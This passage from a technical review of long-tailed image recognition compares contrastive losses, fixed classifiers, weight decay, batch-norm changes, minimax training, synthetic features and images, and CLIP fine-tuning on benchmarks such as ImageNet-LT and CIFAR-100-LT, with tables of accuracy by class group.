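Jeong and colleagues also froze the backbones and fitted linear classifiers on 11 other image datasets, where ImageNet-LT's class prior can't affect the result. Average accuracy was 64.2% for cross-entropy features, 68.5% for SimCLR with a classifier, 68.7% for BCL and 69.1% for FBCL. Contrastive training appears to improve the features, and balancing it adds a little more. However, the test doesn't cover ImageNet-LT's rare classes.

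An ablation suggests that equal feature spread across groups is a poor goal in itself. One variant kept FBCL's averaging over anchors and denominators but dropped the averaging over same-class partners. Feature spread became almost identical in the three groups but was large in all of them, and overall accuracy, at 55.4%, was the lowest of the five variants.

### Learned centres and estimated distributions

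Parametric contrastive learning (PaCo), from 2021, compares each image with learned class centres $c_k$ as well as with other images. *Continuous Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Recognition* (2024) shows that its loss is approximately

$$-\log\frac{\pi_y\big(\alpha\sum_{j\in y}e^{z_i\cdot z_j}+e^{z_i\cdot c_y}\big)}{\sum_k\pi_k\big(\alpha\sum_{j\in k}e^{z_i\cdot z_j}+e^{z_i\cdot c_k}\big)},$$

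where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the other images. With $\alpha=0$ this is exactly Balanced Softmax, and the centres are the classifier's weight vectors. Some of PaCo's advantage over cross-entropy is therefore prior correction. The same is true of BCL, which its inventors combined with a logit-adjusted loss, as *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* (2023) points out.

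In the frozen-feature test on other datasets, PaCo scored 64.6%, barely above cross-entropy. GPaCo scored 66.3%. It is a later version that drops PaCo's second, slowly updated encoder, according to *Equilibrium contrastive learning for imbalanced image classification* (2026). Both trained for only 90 epochs, which may be too short for them. Bao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Normalizing Batch Normalization for Long-Tailed Recognition*, quote 56.0% on ImageNet-LT for PaCo after 180 epochs, compared with 48.9% in the table above, although the backbones may also differ. PaCo's published results also rely on RandAugment, a strong form of data augmentation, according to *Dual Compensation Residual Networks for Class Imbalanced Learning* (2023).

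*Probabilistic Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (ProCo, 2024) addresses the shortage of pairs by modelling the features of each class with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere. ProCo estimates the centre and spread of each class over many batches, then computes the contrastive loss as if it had drawn infinitely many samples. Two images from a tail class therefore no longer need to appear in the same batch. But the estimate for a class with five images still comes from those five images, and if they are all alike, the estimated distribution will be narrow.

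ProCo with FBCL's averaging has the highest overall accuracy in the table. Adding FBCL to DBM, a long-tailed method from 2025, gives the highest Few accuracy, 42.3%. Adding DBM to BCL raises Few accuracy by 5.2 points and lowers Many accuracy by 1.4 points. A shifted decision boundary could produce that pattern, so the features' contribution is unknown without a frozen-feature test.

### Pretraining without labels

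Self-supervised pretraining learns features from images without using labels. Yang and Xu proposed in 2020 that long-tailed training should start from a network pretrained this way. Pretraining on rotation prediction helped Liu and Liu's re-weighted network.

*Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (2021) measures how much imbalance costs each kind of feature. If $A(n,r)$ is the accuracy obtained with features learned from $n$ images at imbalance $r$, the cost is

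$$A(n,1)-A(n,r).$$

This resembles $B(c)$, but it holds the total number of images fixed and uses a single accuracy instead of one per class. The drop in accuracy was smaller for self-supervised features than for supervised ones in every configuration tested.

A smaller drop in accuracy doesn't imply better features, though. A network that falls from 80% to 72% is still more accurate than one that falls from 70% to 68%. Supervised features were more accurate on the original classes when the training set was reasonably large, while self-supervised features did better on other datasets.

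Jeong and colleagues' transfer test included SimCLR trained without labels. A linear classifier on its frozen features averaged 56.4%, almost eight points below cross-entropy. When they instead fine-tuned the whole network on each new dataset, SimCLR beat cross-entropy, 79.6% to 76.3%. Its features were evidently a good starting point but hard to use without fine-tuning. In this test, a label-free loss worked best when combined with a labelled one, reaching 68.5% with frozen features.

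Training without labels also leaves the images imbalanced. If only one rare species has a certain wing pattern, that pattern rarely appears in training, whether or not the labels are used. Liao and colleagues' theory of slow feature growth covers this label-free training.

### Fixing the classifier at equal angles

Under strong imbalance, the weight vectors of rare classes draw together. One way to prevent this is to set the vectors at equal angles and never train them:

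$$W=\sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}}\;U\Big(I-\frac1K\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big).$$

$U$ has perpendicular columns of length one and maps the vectors into feature space. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The weight vectors all have length one, and the backbone has to learn features that align with them.

*Space Alignment Matters* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2026) reports that a method with a fixed classifier raises accuracy from 42.1% to 45.3% on CIFAR-100-LT with imbalance factor 100, but only from 44.3% to 44.7% on the larger ImageNet-LT. Logit adjustment alone does far better on ImageNet-LT.

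Wang and colleagues argue that the missing ingredient is alignment between each class's mean feature and its weight vector. They assume that both sets of vectors are at equal angles but that one is rotated by an angle $\alpha$ relative to the other. As the noise in the features shrinks, the error rate falls exponentially, and the rotation multiplies the upper limit on the exponent by $\cos^2\alpha$. A rotation of 30 degrees lowers the limit by a quarter. Their simplest remedy adds a penalty proportional to

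$$\frac1K\sum_c\big[1-\cos(w_c,\mu_c)\big],$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean feature of class $c$, measured from the common centre. Versions of the idea raised the accuracy of GLMC, a strong method based on mixing images, from 55.9% to 58.3% on CIFAR-100-LT and from 56.3% to 56.7% on ImageNet-LT. These are among the best recent results, but they may owe little to the features. One of the three versions simply rotates the classifier's weight vectors towards the class means, and a nearest class mean classifier would have perfect alignment by construction.

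The attraction-repulsion-balanced loss has a similar motivation. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Collapse Inspired Attraction-Repulsion-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Learning*, blame the merging of rare weight vectors on the strong push they receive from head-class features, and rescale the terms of the softmax to compensate. Multiplying the top and bottom of their fraction by $n_y$ gives

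$$-\log\frac{e^{g_y}}{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n_y}e^{g_k}}=-\log\frac{n_y\,e^{g_y}}{\sum_k n_k\,e^{g_k}},$$

which is Balanced Softmax. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas are similar and present their contribution as a new derivation. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the loss reaches 52.8% on ImageNet-LT, close to the 52.0% for logit adjustment.

### What weight decay contributes

In 2022, Alshammari and colleagues introduced weight balancing, a successful method that relies mainly on weight decay, even though weight decay does not distinguish between classes. The first stage trains the whole network with cross-entropy and weight decay. The second freezes the backbone and trains the classifier with weight decay and a loss that weights each class by the inverse of its size.

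Hasegawa and Sato (2023), in *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem*, found that the two stages of weight balancing have different effects, and that the first separates the classes better. They measured separation with Fisher's discriminant ratio, which compares the variance between classes with the variance within them. On CIFAR-100-LT test images, weight decay raised the ratio from 42 to 107. With the class-weighted loss in the first stage, the ratio reached only 67, which agrees with other evidence that early re-weighting harms features.

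The second stage turns out to be a hidden logit adjustment. Roughly, the reasoning is:

1. At the minimum, the penalty on the weight vector $w_k$ balances a pull towards the mean feature $\mu_k$ of its own class and a push away from the features of all classes.
2. Strong weight decay keeps the logits small, so every predicted probability is near $1/K$. The push is then the average of all the class means.
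3. If the class means are spread evenly around zero, that average vanishes and $w_k$ is proportional to $\mu_k$.

After the first stage, the mean training features of Few classes are two to five times as long as those of Many classes. The second stage therefore gives rare classes longer weight vectors, which raises their logits. The approximation holds only with many classes or strong imbalance, and on CIFAR-10-LT the second stage did not lengthen the rare classes' vectors.

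This decomposition suggests replacing the second stage with an explicit adjustment. In the table, the additive version is ordinary logit adjustment applied after training, and the multiplicative version rescales the weight vectors.

| Training on CIFAR-100-LT | Adjustment | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | none | 64.6 | 36.9 | 11.9 | 38.5 |
| Weight decay | none | 75.9 | 45.3 | 13.9 | 46.0 |
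| Weight decay | additive | 70.7 | 45.7 | 30.9 | 49.6 |
| Weight balancing | second stage | 73.8 | 50.2 | 25.6 | 50.6 |
| Weight decay, fixed equal-angle classifier | none | 76.3 | 46.0 | 15.5 | 46.9 |
| Weight decay, fixed equal-angle classifier | multiplicative | 70.4 | 51.4 | 31.7 | 51.7 |

Weight decay alone adds 11.3 points on Many and 2.0 on Few. The additive adjustment then adds 17.0 on Few and subtracts 5.2 from Many. Almost all of the measured gain for rare classes therefore comes from correcting the prior, though weight decay may also have improved their features in a way that didn't show until the prior was corrected. Testing this would require applying the same adjustment to the network trained without weight decay, which the comparison doesn't include.

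The fixed classifier shows the same pattern. Its weight vectors can't favour any class, yet accuracy on the Few classes is 15.5% without the adjustment and doubles with it. The backbone can still encode the class prior by moving the features of ambiguous images towards the vectors of head classes.

More weight decay isn't always better, since it can also hasten minority collapse, as it did in Fang and colleagues' networks.

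### Strengthening the features of rare classes

Bao and colleagues start from the observation that features specific to rare classes are often present but weak. Batch normalisation standardises each feature to $\hat x_k$ and then outputs $\gamma_k\hat x_k+\beta_k$, with learned values of $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$. Head-class images do most of the training, so the network may learn small values for a feature that only rare classes need. Their method, normalised batch normalisation (NBN), replaces the learned values with

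$$\gamma = s\,\frac{\tilde\gamma}{\|\tilde\gamma\|},\qquad \beta = s\,\frac{\tilde\beta}{\|\tilde\beta\|},$$

where the network learns one shared scale $s$ and the two directions. While $s$ is growing, which it does for most of training, the gradient shrinks the largest entries of $\tilde\gamma$ most, so the features become more even in strength.

To check that class-specific features exist, Bao and colleagues switched off groups of features in an ordinary network. Removing the features most specific to rare classes lowered Few accuracy from 6.3% to 5.3% and barely changed Many accuracy. Removing features that both groups use lowered Few accuracy to 3.5%. Rare classes therefore depended more on shared features than on the features specific to them.

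Scaling a feature up can't by itself make classes easier to separate, since a linear classifier can undo the scaling by dividing its weight by the same factor. Any real improvement has to come from how the backbone trains. Bao and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-LT by freezing the backbone and retraining the classifier as in cRT:

| Network | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original classifier | 64.2 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 42.2 |
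| NBN, original classifier | 67.1 | 40.9 | 13.4 | 47.3 |
| Ordinary, retrained classifier | 59.3 | 43.8 | 26.2 | 47.4 |
| NBN, retrained classifier | 63.5 | 46.2 | 24.1 | 49.9 |
| NBN, retrained classifier and scale | 63.3 | 47.4 | 26.8 | 50.7 |

With the original classifiers, NBN doubles accuracy on Few. After retraining, it trails by 2.1 points on Few, or leads by 0.6 if the second stage also retunes $s$. It keeps its gains on Many and Medium, so by this test NBN improved the features of those two groups but not those of Few, the group it was meant to help.

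The result on Few is uncertain because the retrained classifier had fewer than 20 images per class. In another comparison, Bao and colleagues added NBN to Balanced Softmax, which already corrects for the prior, and Few accuracy still rose from 30.2% to 33.4%, with gains of 2.3 points on Many and 2.8 on Medium. On balanced CIFAR and ImageNet, NBN changed accuracy by less than half a point in either direction, so it isn't a general improvement to the network. Its best ImageNet-LT result, 58.2%, comes from combining it with RIDE, a four-expert model that scores 56.8% alone. The combination reaches 36.7% on Few, only 0.7 points above RIDE alone.

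### Training for the worst class

Minimax training aims to make the least accurate class as accurate as possible:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{q}\,\sum_y q_y\,e_y(\theta),$$

where $e_y(\theta)$ is the error rate on class $y$ for a network with weights $\theta$, and the target prior $q$ can put all its weight on the class with the highest error. Choi and Seo (2025), in *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, alternate between training the network for the current $q$ and moving $q$ towards the worst class. Their training loss is

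$$-\log\frac{e^{g_y+\tau(\log\pi_y-\log q_y)}}{\sum_k e^{g_k+\tau(\log\pi_k-\log q_k)}},$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If $\tau=1$ and $q$ is the same for all classes, this is Balanced Softmax. The method is therefore a prior correction whose target depends on accuracy as well as on class counts.

Choi and Seo's method helps when two rare classes are the same size but one overlaps more with its neighbours. It favours the harder class, while ordinary logit adjustment gives both the same offset. They report the highest worst-class accuracy among the methods they compared. They also report that their loss doesn't damage the features in the way re-weighting can, which is a weaker claim than saying it improves them.

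The gain may come with higher error on other classes. In the earlier example of a compact class and a spread-out one, the minimax boundary equalizes the two error rates without changing the average error.

The method also needs held-out data, which is scarce for tail classes. A large network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, so its training errors don't show which class is worst. Choi and Seo therefore hold out part of the training set to update $q$, then merge the two parts for a final round of training. Moving $q$ towards the worst class requires knowing only which class that is, which is more robust than relying on every estimated error rate. But if a class has five images and one is held out, its measured accuracy can only be 0% or 100%.

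## Can synthetic examples or a pretrained model make up for scarce data?

Suppose the features of a class have variance $\sigma^2$ along some direction, and the training set contains $n$ independent images of it. The average of those images estimates the true class mean with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If two classes are equally spread out, the estimated mean of a class with five images has 256 times the variance of the estimated mean of a class with 1,280. Its typical error is 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for the larger class. The spread is even harder to estimate. Five images can differ from their mean in at most four independent directions, while a ResNet-50's feature vector has 2,048 dimensions, so the estimated variance in every other direction is zero.

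A loss function can only change how much the five images count. That can be enough if the images cover the class's true range evenly. If they cover only a small part of it, as in the king eider example, the model needs information from outside the class's own training images. Ma, Jiao and colleagues argue this in *Geometric Prior Guided Feature Representation Learning for Long-Tailed Classification* (2024). The information can come from other classes, from generated images, or from a model pretrained on other data.

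### How much a class can gain by borrowing

Borrowing replaces some random error with a systematic one. Let $s^2$ be the total variance of a class over all its features, and suppose a similar class has a known mean at distance $b$ from the true mean of the rare class. A weighted average that gives the borrowed mean weight $\beta$ has an expected squared error of

$$(1-\beta)^2\,\frac{s^2}{n}+\beta^2 b^2,$$

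which is smallest at

$$\beta=\frac{s^2/n}{s^2/n+b^2}.$$

Suppose a class has 50 features with variance 1 each, and the donor class is 4 away. With five images, the best weight on the donor is 0.38, and borrowing cuts the error from 10 to 6.2. With 100 images, the best weight is only 0.03, and the error barely changes. If the donor is 10 away, the error of the five-image class falls only to 9.1. Borrowing is therefore worthwhile when a class has very few images and a donor class is close to it.

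### Features drawn from similar classes

Vigneswaran, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification*, apply this idea to a network with a frozen backbone:

1. Compute the mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ of every class's training features.
2. For each training feature $z$ of a smaller class, find the $M$ classes with the nearest means (two or three in their experiments).
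3. Define a normal distribution with mean $\frac{1}{M+1}\big(z+\sum_k\mu_k\big)$ and covariance $\frac1M\sum_k\Sigma_k$, where the sums run over those classes. An optional constant widens it.
4. Draw new features until every class has as many as the largest one, then retrain the classifier.

A class with five real images in a dataset whose largest class has 500 thus gets 495 synthetic features. The results on a long-tailed version of mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, were:

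| Method | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 65.5 | 29.4 | 8.6 | 35.8 |
| cRT | 66.0 | 32.0 | 29.3 | 43.1 |
| Generated once | 68.1 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 42.8 |
| Generated anew each epoch | 68.3 | 34.3 | 29.4 | 44.7 |

Generated features triple the original accuracy on the Few classes, but so does cRT, which repeats real features. Generated features beat cRT by 0.1 points on Few and by 2.3 on each of the other groups, so the classes with the least data gained the least from generating features instead of repeating them. First attempts to use generated features on ImageNet brought no significant improvement.

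The donor classes help to explain this. In CIFAR-100-LT, tigers borrowed from leopards and lions, which is sensible, but turtles borrowed from telephones and rays, and tulips from rabbits and cattle. The search always returns a nearest class, even when none is similar. It also relies on the features of the few training images, which may be far from those of the class's other images.

Even a plausible donor can reduce accuracy, because it is often the class that is most important to tell apart from the tail class. Suppose the donor is a head class with mean 0 along one feature, the tail class has mean 4, and both have variance 1. If the synthetic features centre at 2, a boundary midway between them and the head class lies at 1 instead of 2. Accuracy on the tail class rises from 97.7% to 99.9%, while accuracy on the head class falls from 97.7% to 84.1%.

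Zhang and Xiang (2022), in *Long-Tailed Classification with Gradual Balanced Loss and Adaptive Feature Generation*, found that adding generated tail features consistently lowered accuracy on head classes. To counter this, they added a penalty that keeps the retrained classifier's predictions close to those of the original network. They also let the weight on the donors vary by class, raising it when validation accuracy improves and lowering it when accuracy falls. This is a practical substitute for the best $\beta$, which nobody can compute without knowing the true mean. However, it requires validation images, and the smallest classes have few images to set aside.

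If the backbone stays frozen, generated features can reduce only the part of the error that comes from the classifier. Zhang and Xiang's oracle classifier test on CIFAR-100 roughly measures this part. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 57.3% with a backbone trained by cross-entropy on CIFAR-100-LT, and from 50.8% to 56.7% with one trained by Balanced Softmax. For backbones like these, about 57% is the ceiling for any method that only adds synthetic features for the classifier.

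### Borrowing the spread alone

Ma and colleagues keep each tail feature where it is and borrow only the directions in which a class varies. They describe a class by the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, $\xi_1,\xi_2,\ldots$, with variances $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\cdots$. On three ten-class datasets, the first five directions held more than 80% of the variance. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, similar classes varied in similar directions, and the resemblance weakened as the classes became less alike. Each tail class therefore borrows from its most similar head class $h$:

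$$z' = z+\sum_j \epsilon_j\,\lambda_j^{h}\,\xi_j^{h},\qquad \epsilon_j\sim N(0,1).$$

The formula exaggerates the donor's spread along its main directions because it uses the variance $\lambda_j$ instead of the standard deviation $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$. Along a direction with variance 4, features should move by about 2, but the formula moves them by about 4.

On ImageNet-LT with a ResNeXt-50, retraining the classifier with these features gives accuracies of 65.1% on Many, 51.6% on Medium and 38.3% on Few. A third stage freezes the classifier and tunes the backbone to fit it, which raises overall accuracy from 55.2% to 55.5% but lowers accuracy on Few to 37.8%.

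Ma and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming without evidence that head and tail classes have the same variance. Their objection is reasonable, but their own method improves accuracy little. On CIFAR-100-LT with imbalance factor 100, it reaches 50.9%, compared with 50.6% for a 2023 method that assumes equal variance. At imbalance factor 50, both reach 54.1%.

Both approaches also miss variation that is unique to the rare class. Examples from a head class can show how birds in general vary with pose and lighting, but not a winter plumage that only the rare species has.

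### Synthetic points at the boundary

In July 2026, Terven and colleagues tried placing synthetic points next to the decision boundary, where a rare class seems to need them most. For each training feature, their method finds the highest-scoring wrong class and moves the feature towards it until the scores for the correct and wrong classes are about equal. It then shifts the point slightly sideways. Training penalises the classifier if the correct class's score at that point does not exceed the wrong class's score by a set margin, which is larger for rarer classes.

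On CIFAR-100-LT with imbalance factor 100, the added points lowered accuracy on the Few classes from 25.1% to 20.7%, while overall accuracy barely changed (41.1% and 40.9%). The backbone was frozen in both cases, and the figures are averages over three runs. Reducing the penalty's weight or shortening the search for the boundary didn't restore the lost accuracy.

Terven and colleagues blame the choice of rival class, because the highest-scoring rival of a tail image is often a head class. The synthetic point then lands near a region with many real head-class images. Training the classifier to assign that point to the tail class pulls the tail class's weight vector towards the head class and away from the tail class's own images.

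A run with randomly chosen rivals supports this explanation, since its accuracy on the Few classes was 26.1%. But it was a single run, and its lead over plain retraining is about the size of the normal variation between runs. The result suggests that random rivals avoid the harm, but it doesn't show that the points help.

### Images from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In principle, it could supply any number of new pictures of a rare class, and these could train the backbone as well as the classifier. But a diffusion model trained on long-tailed data has only the same five pictures of that class to learn from.

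*Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) reports that a standard diffusion model overfits tail classes. The synthetic tail images are highly similar to one another and mostly concentrate around the training images, so they add little beyond repeated sampling of the real ones. *CORAL* (Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a different failure, in which tail classes overlap heavily with head classes in the model's innermost layer and the generated tail images take on head-class features. Both papers propose changes to training that make tail images more varied and realistic. Any variety beyond the real tail images still has to come from the other classes, so it again matters whether those classes are suitable donors.

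A generator pretrained on a much larger collection brings in outside information, but its images may differ from the real ones in style or content. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) cites this gap as the main reason images generated from class names alone don't match real training data. The paper's method also conditions the generator on altered versions of real training images, which keeps the output closer to the dataset.

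More varied synthetic images are more likely to have the wrong labels. A generator that stays close to the real images repeats them, but one that strays too far may produce a picture labelled "garlic bread" that looks like French toast. *Synthetic Data Augmentation using Pre-trained Diffusion Models for Long-tailed Food Image Classification* (2025) uses those two foods as a test case and steers generation towards varied images that stay distinct from similar-looking classes. The choice of generated images also made a large difference in the resampling experiments on balanced data.

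More varied images are useful only if a classifier trained on them does better on real ones. Terven and colleagues list published results for two recent methods:

- A 2026 method that generates images near decision boundaries reached 51.2% on CIFAR-100-LT and 30.1% on its Few classes. The same list gives 50.8% and 33.4% for Balanced Softmax, which needs no generator.
- A 2025 method that synthesises exploratory examples reached 56.5% on CIFAR-100-LT and 57.2% on ImageNet-LT when combined with GLMC. GLMC alone scored 55.9% and 56.3% in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

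Training recipes differ between these papers, so gaps of a point or less mean little. Nothing in the reported results suggests that generated images have solved the shortage of tail data.

### Starting from CLIP

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on image-text pairs from the web to give an image and its caption similar features. It can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification, by comparing an image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on ImageNet-LT's imbalanced classes, and its accuracy on the benchmark is nearly the same across the groups, at 67.9% on Many, 66.3% on Medium and 66.0% on Few.

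Training on the long-tailed data can bring the gap back. Shi and colleagues, in the 2024 study that derived the extra term in Balanced Softmax, compared three ways of adapting CLIP with a logit-adjusted loss: updating the whole image network, training only a classifier, and lightweight fine-tuning (LIFT), which trains a classifier and small modules added to each layer. On ImageNet-LT, these modules have 0.62 million weights, compared with about 86 million in the image network.

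| Dataset | What training updates | Many | Few | All | Few, on training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Whole network | 80.8 | 52.1 | 72.9 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet-LT | Classifier | 76.6 | 67.2 | 73.5 | 91.7 |
| ImageNet-LT | Classifier and modules | 80.2 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 88.9 |
| Places-LT | Whole network | 51.0 | 35.3 | 46.4 | 66.8 |
| Places-LT | Classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 | 48.5 | 79.1 |
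| Places-LT | Classifier and modules | 51.3 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 71.1 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Whole network | 70.3 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.8 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Classifier | 46.7 | 62.1 | 57.9 | 85.4 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Classifier and modules | 72.4 | 81.1 | 79.1 | 99.4 |

On the first two datasets, full fine-tuning raises accuracy on the Many classes but lowers it on the Few classes by 11 to 15 points, compared with training the classifier alone. The overall difference on ImageNet-LT is small, and it disappears when both methods average their predictions over five crops of each image (74.4% each). The follow-up, *LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025), reran the comparison and found a larger difference, with 71.6% for full fine-tuning and 73.6% for the classifier alone. On iNaturalist, however, full fine-tuning is more accurate by almost 15 points.

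Shi and colleagues attribute the harm to a shift in the features of tail classes. They measured how similar each image's features are to the average for its class. After full fine-tuning, these similarities no longer matched between training and test images of tail classes, but after light fine-tuning they were almost the same. The small number of images per class can't explain this difference, because both methods used the same images.

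The training accuracies complicate this account. Full fine-tuning correctly classifies only 72.8% of the Few training images on ImageNet-LT, compared with 91.7% when only the classifier is trained. Its accuracy also drops slightly less from training to test, by 20.7 points against 24.5. So part of the problem is that ten epochs of full fine-tuning had not yet fitted the rare images. A higher learning rate fitted 86.0% of them, but test accuracy fell to 43.4%, so the better fit didn't carry over to new images.

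The choice of which weights to update in training seems to matter much less than how many are updated. Shi and colleagues also tuned an arbitrary selection of weights from each layer, and got the best results when they tuned 0.1% to 2% of the weights. With predictions averaged over crops of each image, this method reached 77.8% accuracy on ImageNet-LT, compared with 78.3% for the best added modules.

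### What CLIP supplies for a rare class

LIFT reaches 71.5% accuracy on the Few classes of ImageNet-LT, compared with the 41.0% that Shi and colleagues quote for a vision transformer of the same size without outside data. No method in the earlier sections improved the Few classes by anything close to this. But good features weren't enough on their own. Zero-shot CLIP reached 66.0% on the Few classes, yet when Shi and colleagues trained a classifier on the same frozen image features with ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy was only 13.8%. Adding the modules raised it to 33.7%. Correcting the prior with logit adjustment gave the largest gain even with these features, raising accuracy to 61.7%, and starting the classifier from text features brought it to 71.5%.

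The text features replace exactly what five images can't provide. To start the classifier, Shi and colleagues set each class's weight vector to CLIP's features for the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name. This is an estimate of where the class lies, and its error doesn't depend on $n$. If so, it should help mainly the small classes, which is what happened (ImageNet-LT, with predictions averaged over crops):

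| Starting point for the classifier | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.8 | 75.9 | 63.2 |
| Average features of the training images | 81.3 | 76.8 | 69.4 |
| Text features of the class name | 81.3 | 77.4 | 73.4 |

This works only if CLIP has learned what the name refers to. On iNaturalist, zero-shot CLIP gets about 4% accuracy in every group. It can usually identify broad categories such as the kingdom or phylum, but not the species. A classifier trained on CLIP's image features does much better, at 57.9%, but is still below the 65.2% of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with cRT. The features themselves need to change on this dataset, which explains why full fine-tuning helps. This also fits the effect of training LIFT for longer. Going from 10 to 30 epochs lowers accuracy on the Few group of ImageNet-LT from 71.5% to 69.4%, while going from 5 to 30 epochs raises overall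 accuracy on iNaturalist from 67.3% to 80.1%.

The choice of pretraining data matters too. The 2025 follow-up also starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a labelled collection with about 21,000 categories. This network does better than CLIP on iNaturalist (81.1% against 79.2%) and worse on Places-LT (48.1% against 51.5%). It has no text features, so its classifier starts from class averages, which may account for some of the difference on Places-LT.

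ImageNet-LT is an easy test of pretraining because its tail classes are only artificially rare, and the web has plenty of pictures of the same objects. The results show that data from elsewhere can substitute for missing training images, but not how well CLIP would recognize a disease with only five known photographs.

### Tails in the pretraining data

The web collections used for pretraining are themselves long-tailed. In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the effects of this imbalance persist after light fine-tuning. They couldn't count the images per class in CLIP's training data, so they estimated the class prior by finding the offsets that gave zero-shot CLIP the lowest loss on held-out images. They then grouped classes both by this estimate and by the number of fine-tuning images.

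Logit adjustment largely removed the bias caused by class counts in the fine-tuning data, but the gap between classes with high and low estimated pretraining frequency remained. Classes that were rare by both measures did worst. Adding the estimated pretraining prior to the offset in the training loss left overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT at 77.1%. Subtracting that prior from zero-shot CLIP's logits and combining its outputs with the fine-tuned model's after training gave 77.4%.

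The likely reason is that logit adjustment did little to teach the backbone what it had not learned in pretraining. In nearest-neighbour tests, switching from cross-entropy to logit adjustment changed accuracy on the few-shot classes by only 0.3 points on ImageNet-LT and 0.8 on Places-LT.

Any class that CLIP classifies poorly, for whatever reason, will look rare in the estimated prior, so some of the surviving gap could be due to class difficulty. Comparing CLIP models that have the same architecture but different pretraining data is less affected by this problem. On Places-LT, the zero-shot accuracy of two such models differs by an average of 10 to 12 points per class, and light fine-tuning reduces the difference to 3 or 4 points. With 100 test images per class, much of the remaining difference could be due to chance.

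Chen and colleagues propose a further correction and report an average gain of about 1.7 points per dataset. The survey *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) still lists diagnosing inherited bias and fine-tuning under extreme imbalance as open problems.

### What each remedy needs and risks

The natural comparison for synthetic examples or a pretrained model is more real images. In Van Horn and Perona's bird experiment, training on ten times as many photographs of every species more than doubled accuracy on the tail species.

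| Remedy | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More real images | Access to the rare class and people to label it | Cost, or no further examples exist |
| Features borrowed from other classes | A well-sampled class that varies in a similar way | Unsuitable donors, and boundaries that cut into head classes |
| Synthetic points near boundaries | A good choice of rival class | Pulls the tail class towards head classes |
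| Images from a generator trained on the same data | Compute to train the generator | Near-copies, or head-class features in tail images |
| Images from a pretrained generator | A generator that has learned the class | Images unlike the real ones, or with the wrong label |
| Light tuning of a pretrained model | Pretraining data that cover the class, plus prior correction | Gaps inherited from pretraining, which class counts don't reveal |

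Training a prior-corrected classifier on the pretrained model's frozen features takes little compute and can help someone choose between the last two remedies and collecting more data. If the frozen features already separate the rare classes well on held-out images, light tuning is a sensible next step. If they don't, the backbone has to learn the missing distinctions from images that show them. Zero-shot accuracy alone is not a sufficient check, since it would have been a reason to reject CLIP on iNaturalist, where LIFT later reached 79.1%.
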